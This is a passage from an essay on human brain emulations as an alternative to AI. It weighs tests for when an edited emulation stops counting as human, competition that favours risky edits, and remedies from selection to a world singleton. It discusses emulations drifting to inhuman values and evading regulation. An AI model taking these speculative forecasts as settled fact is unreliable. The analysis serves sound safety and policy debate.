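This pessimism depends partly on a claim that a human emulation would be no more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system. Governments that imposed a moratorium on AI development would presumably have done so because they didn't trust AI systems, so the comparison favours emulations most in that world. Emulations would therefore be practical in the same world where people most wanted an alternative to designed AI. But this argument supports only unaltered emulations, because an enhanced one would have to persuade the same governments that she was not another AI system of the kind they had just banned.

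### When does an emulation become neuromorphic AI?

Those governments would need a definition, because a sufficiently altered emulation may resemble neuromorphic AI more than the person it copies. Regulators could test whether the mind descends from a particular person, whether it still works like a human brain, or whether evidence about humans still predicts its behavior. These tests give different answers for three enhanced emulations.

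| Test | 1,000 times human speed | Doubled cortex | No fatigue or fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Similarity of mechanism | Passes | Unclear | Passes, because little has changed |
| Evidence about humans still predicts it | Passes at first, then weakens | Probably passes for basic drives, fails for its plans | Passes in ordinary life, fails when it is in danger or overworked |

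Descent is the easiest test to apply. A project can keep a log that starts with the scan and lists every later change, and a court might use it to decide who owns a house or who is married to whom. But the test is nearly useless for safety because every enhanced emulation passes it. A mind with 10,000 edits descends from the original person as much as one with none. A generic emulation built from many people's scans fails, although it may work more like a human brain than any of the three minds in the table.

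Measures of similarity of mechanism depend on what engineers count, even though this criterion sounds more scientific. The cortex contains about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If engineers double the cortex, 86 billion of the resulting 102 billion neurons, or 84%, are still the person's own. If they count only the cortex, which does most of the planning and reasoning, the figure is 50%. If they compare the rules by which the neurons work, the enhanced brain is the same as the original.

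This test also treats small changes as harmless. Removing fear might take only a slight adjustment to a few circuits, leaving more than 99% of the brain the same. But fear restrains people in many of the situations that matter most for safety, such as when a plan could get them punished or killed. Eth's J-shaped curve, which relates an AI's safety to its similarity to the human brain, has the same weakness. A mind could be very near the human end of the curve and still lack a feature that makes humans safe.

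The predictive test fits the emulation-first case best, because that case relies on what people already know about human beings. If the emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has company and something to do, what her friends know about her should predict her behavior well for her first subjective years. However, Hanson expects emulated minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, and in 1994 he suggested that they might go mad after a few hundred or a few thousand years. At her speed, 300 subjective years take less than four months. By then, no evidence from ordinary human lives covers a mind her age, even though nobody has edited her brain.

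Some human evidence about life without fear comes from a woman researchers call S.M., who lost both amygdalae (small structures deep in the brain) to a disease. She handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without being frightened, but she panicked when researchers gave her air high in carbon dioxide to breathe. Her case suggests that fear has more than one source, and that engineers who removed one might be surprised by what remained. But only a few such patients exist, and none of them could also work without tiring.

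Operators could avoid most fatigue by restarting a rested copy for each task, and that copy would still pass all three tests. An emulation edited to work for a subjective year without tiring would be much harder to predict, because fatigue also makes people stop and reconsider.

To apply the predictive test, researchers could ask people who know the original to predict what she will do in a series of staged situations, then put both an altered and an unaltered copy through them. If the predictions are right 80% of the time for the unaltered copy and 79% for the altered one, human evidence still applies, but if they are right only 60% of the time for the altered copy, much of it doesn't. Average accuracy can miss a change that matters only in rare situations. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 situations are frightening, and removing fear changes the copy's behaviour in all five. Overall accuracy would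 fall by at most half a percentage point. Researchers would therefore need to choose many situations in which they expect the edit to matter.

A good imitation could also pass the behavioral test. People can often predict a language model's replies from what a human would say, because the model learned from human writing, but this doesn't make it an emulation. The mechanism test is therefore still useful, because two minds that work the same way are more likely to behave alike in situations nobody has tested. A regulator could require an altered emulation to pass both tests, and approve her for some jobs but not others. Someone with no fear might be a reliable mathematician but a much less reliable prison guard.

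### How competition pushes past a limit

Even a well-chosen limit may not last if the people who cross it gain an advantage. Shulman explains how this could happen once emulations are cheap enough to do most work. As long as an emulation earns more than her hardware costs, someone can profit by copying her. The extra workers push wages down until an emulation's pay just covers her hardware. Shulman calls these subsistence wages, because a worker who earns any less cannot afford to keep running.

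Suppose the hardware costs $1 an hour and an unaltered emulation's work sells for $1. An edit then raises output by 10%. The altered emulation earns $1.10 an hour, so her owners make more copies, and the price of the work falls until they too only break even. An hour of unaltered work now sells for

$1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 91 cents

which no longer pays for the hardware. The unaltered emulations must accept the edit, find someone to subsidise them or stop running.

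Owners have little financial reason to avoid the risks. If the edit drives 2% of the copies insane each year, and each of them loses a whole year's work, the owners lose 2% of output and gain 10%. They can delete the insane copies and restart them from a saved state. If the edit changes the workers' values without affecting their work, the owners lose nothing. Shulman, citing Yudkowsky, warns that competition could force almost everyone to adopt such changes and over time produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

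Shulman's superorganisms would also be well placed to fund new edits. An enhanced emulation who copied herself without limit would soon drive down her own wages, leaving little profit for whoever had funded the research. A group with shared aims could limit its copying, keep its prices up and spend the profits on more experiments. Shulman also considers such groups useful for enforcing rules about experiments on emulations, so the groups best able to enforce the rules might also gain the most from breaking them.

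States face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. The first bans risky edits and doubles its economy every four weeks, while the second allows them and doubles every three. After a year, the first economy has doubled 13 times and the second about 17.3 times, so the second is 20 times larger. Shulman expects that other countries will drop their rules to avoid being dominated, or that the winner will spread its values abroad, perhaps by force.

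This depends on how much growth the risky edits add. Hanson thinks they may add little, because people already vary enough. He expects that as wages fall, the labour market will fill with copies of a few people who are capable, willing to work for very little and glad to be alive even when life is hard. Investors could speed this up by looking for such people and lending them money to copy themselves. He mentions that someone could also try drugs, or even torture, on copies that all start from the same state, but he doesn't advocate this and suspects nobody would need it.

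If Hanson is right, a ban on editing would be easier to enforce but would protect less. Employers could fill the world with copies of the hardest-working people without changing a synapse. Each copy would pass every test for being human, but the population's values would still be very unusual for humans.

Wage pressure would begin only once emulations cost less than human professionals, which is a long way off at 2026 prices, so governments would have time to make rules. But rivalry between states could start with the first emulation, since a government may pay almost any price for an edit it thinks would win a war.

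### What competition might remove

Bostrom's 2004 essay describes where such pressure could lead if nobody controlled it. In his first scenario, emulated people start buying mental abilities from specialists, for example by renting an excellent arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic. They then hire language modules to express their thoughts and executive modules to manage their lives. People who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, so competitors gradually drive them out of business. Each purchase makes sense, but in the end there may be no complete minds left. If none of the remaining systems is conscious, the result would be a rich and technologically advanced civilisation with no one to experience it.

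His second scenario could happen even if everyone stayed conscious. Humour, love, games, music and friendship may once have helped people survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they always will. The most successful workers might be those who do only repetitive work.

*Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay on the same danger, compares people who shed their human traits to Spiegelman's monster, the product of a laboratory experiment in which viral RNA needed only to be copied. Shorter strands were copied faster, and over many rounds the RNA lost more than four-fifths of its length, including the genes it had needed for infection. The essay argues that technology will make it easier for people to discard whatever they no longer need, and that those who refuse may lose out to those who don't.

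Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. Modules might work well only in combinations about as complex as a human mind, in which case competition would preserve something like people. Art and humour might survive as ways to show off one's abilities, like a peacock's tail. He doubts that this would be enough to preserve them, because an advanced society could have an auditor inspect someone's abilities directly, which would take fewer resources than having her demonstrate them by writing poetry.

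Bostrom and Hanson disagree about how bad it would be for ordinary people to survive as a small minority. Suppose 10 million people keep their leisure and never increase in number, while 10 million tireless workers double every year. After ten years the first group makes up only 0.1% of the population. Hanson advises people who don't want to be copied many times to get used to leaving a rich but marginal line of descendants. Bostrom thinks this outcome would still be a disaster, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

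### Careful selection, regulation and world government

The mildest remedy is Shulman's advice to select, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully. Kind, cautious emulations have a better chance of agreeing on rules before competition changes them. Bostrom doubts that careful selection could be enough. At least some people alive today would happily give up leisure or outsource their minds to multiply, and he sees no practical and ethical way to keep all of them out. Someone could also become such a person later through ordinary learning and growth.

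Even a few exceptions could matter quickly. If 1 emulation in 1,000 belongs to a lineage that doubles every three weeks, and all the others double every four, the faster lineage will make up half the population after about 120 weeks, so careful selection would have delayed this outcome by a little over two years.

Regulation could slow the faster lineage. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds to banning outsourcing, because some outsourcing is useful. Governments could treat edits similarly. In the wage example, a tax of about 9% on the altered emulations' output would cancel their advantage. A tax would work for edits that do harm only when they become common, but it would be a poor response to an edit that might produce a single very dangerous mind. Bostrom does consider an outright ban for the most dangerous kinds of agent.

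Hanson gives reasons to expect bans to fail. Without a world government or strong international agreements, some country will develop what the others forbid, and even with a world government people may develop it in secret. Like Eckersley and Sandberg, he also thinks delay would make the eventual change more sudden. He was writing about bans on uploading and copying, but an edit to an emulation would be easier to hide than a whole emulation industry.

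An international halt to AI development would make regulation more practical than Hanson assumed. Its inspectors would already be watching large data centres, and an early emulation that needs at least 10,000 AI chips would be hard to hide from them. The inspectors could demand to see the emulation's software and the log of changes. As hardware improved, emulations would fit into smaller buildings and the inspectors would find fewer of them.

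Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a power with no outside rival. If one country spends part of its wealth on protecting leisure and whole minds, a country that spends everything on growth will overtake it, so local rules only shift the competition to states. Governments that expect to lose may even abandon such rules before they are overtaken. A singleton can give up some growth without falling behind a rival. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or a dictatorship, and it could leave most of daily life alone. Bostrom does not want to freeze society to prevent any dangerous change. He thinks a singleton could permit experiments because it could still step in if one went wrong.

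Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. A police force of saved copies would make such a regime even harder to remove. Bostrom treats whether anyone should work towards a singleton now as a separate question.

A singleton might also arrive too late. Shulman expects emulations to try to create one if they can, but he warns that competition may already have given them quite inhuman values. The singleton would have the power to stop further change and would use it to protect the values its members had at the time.
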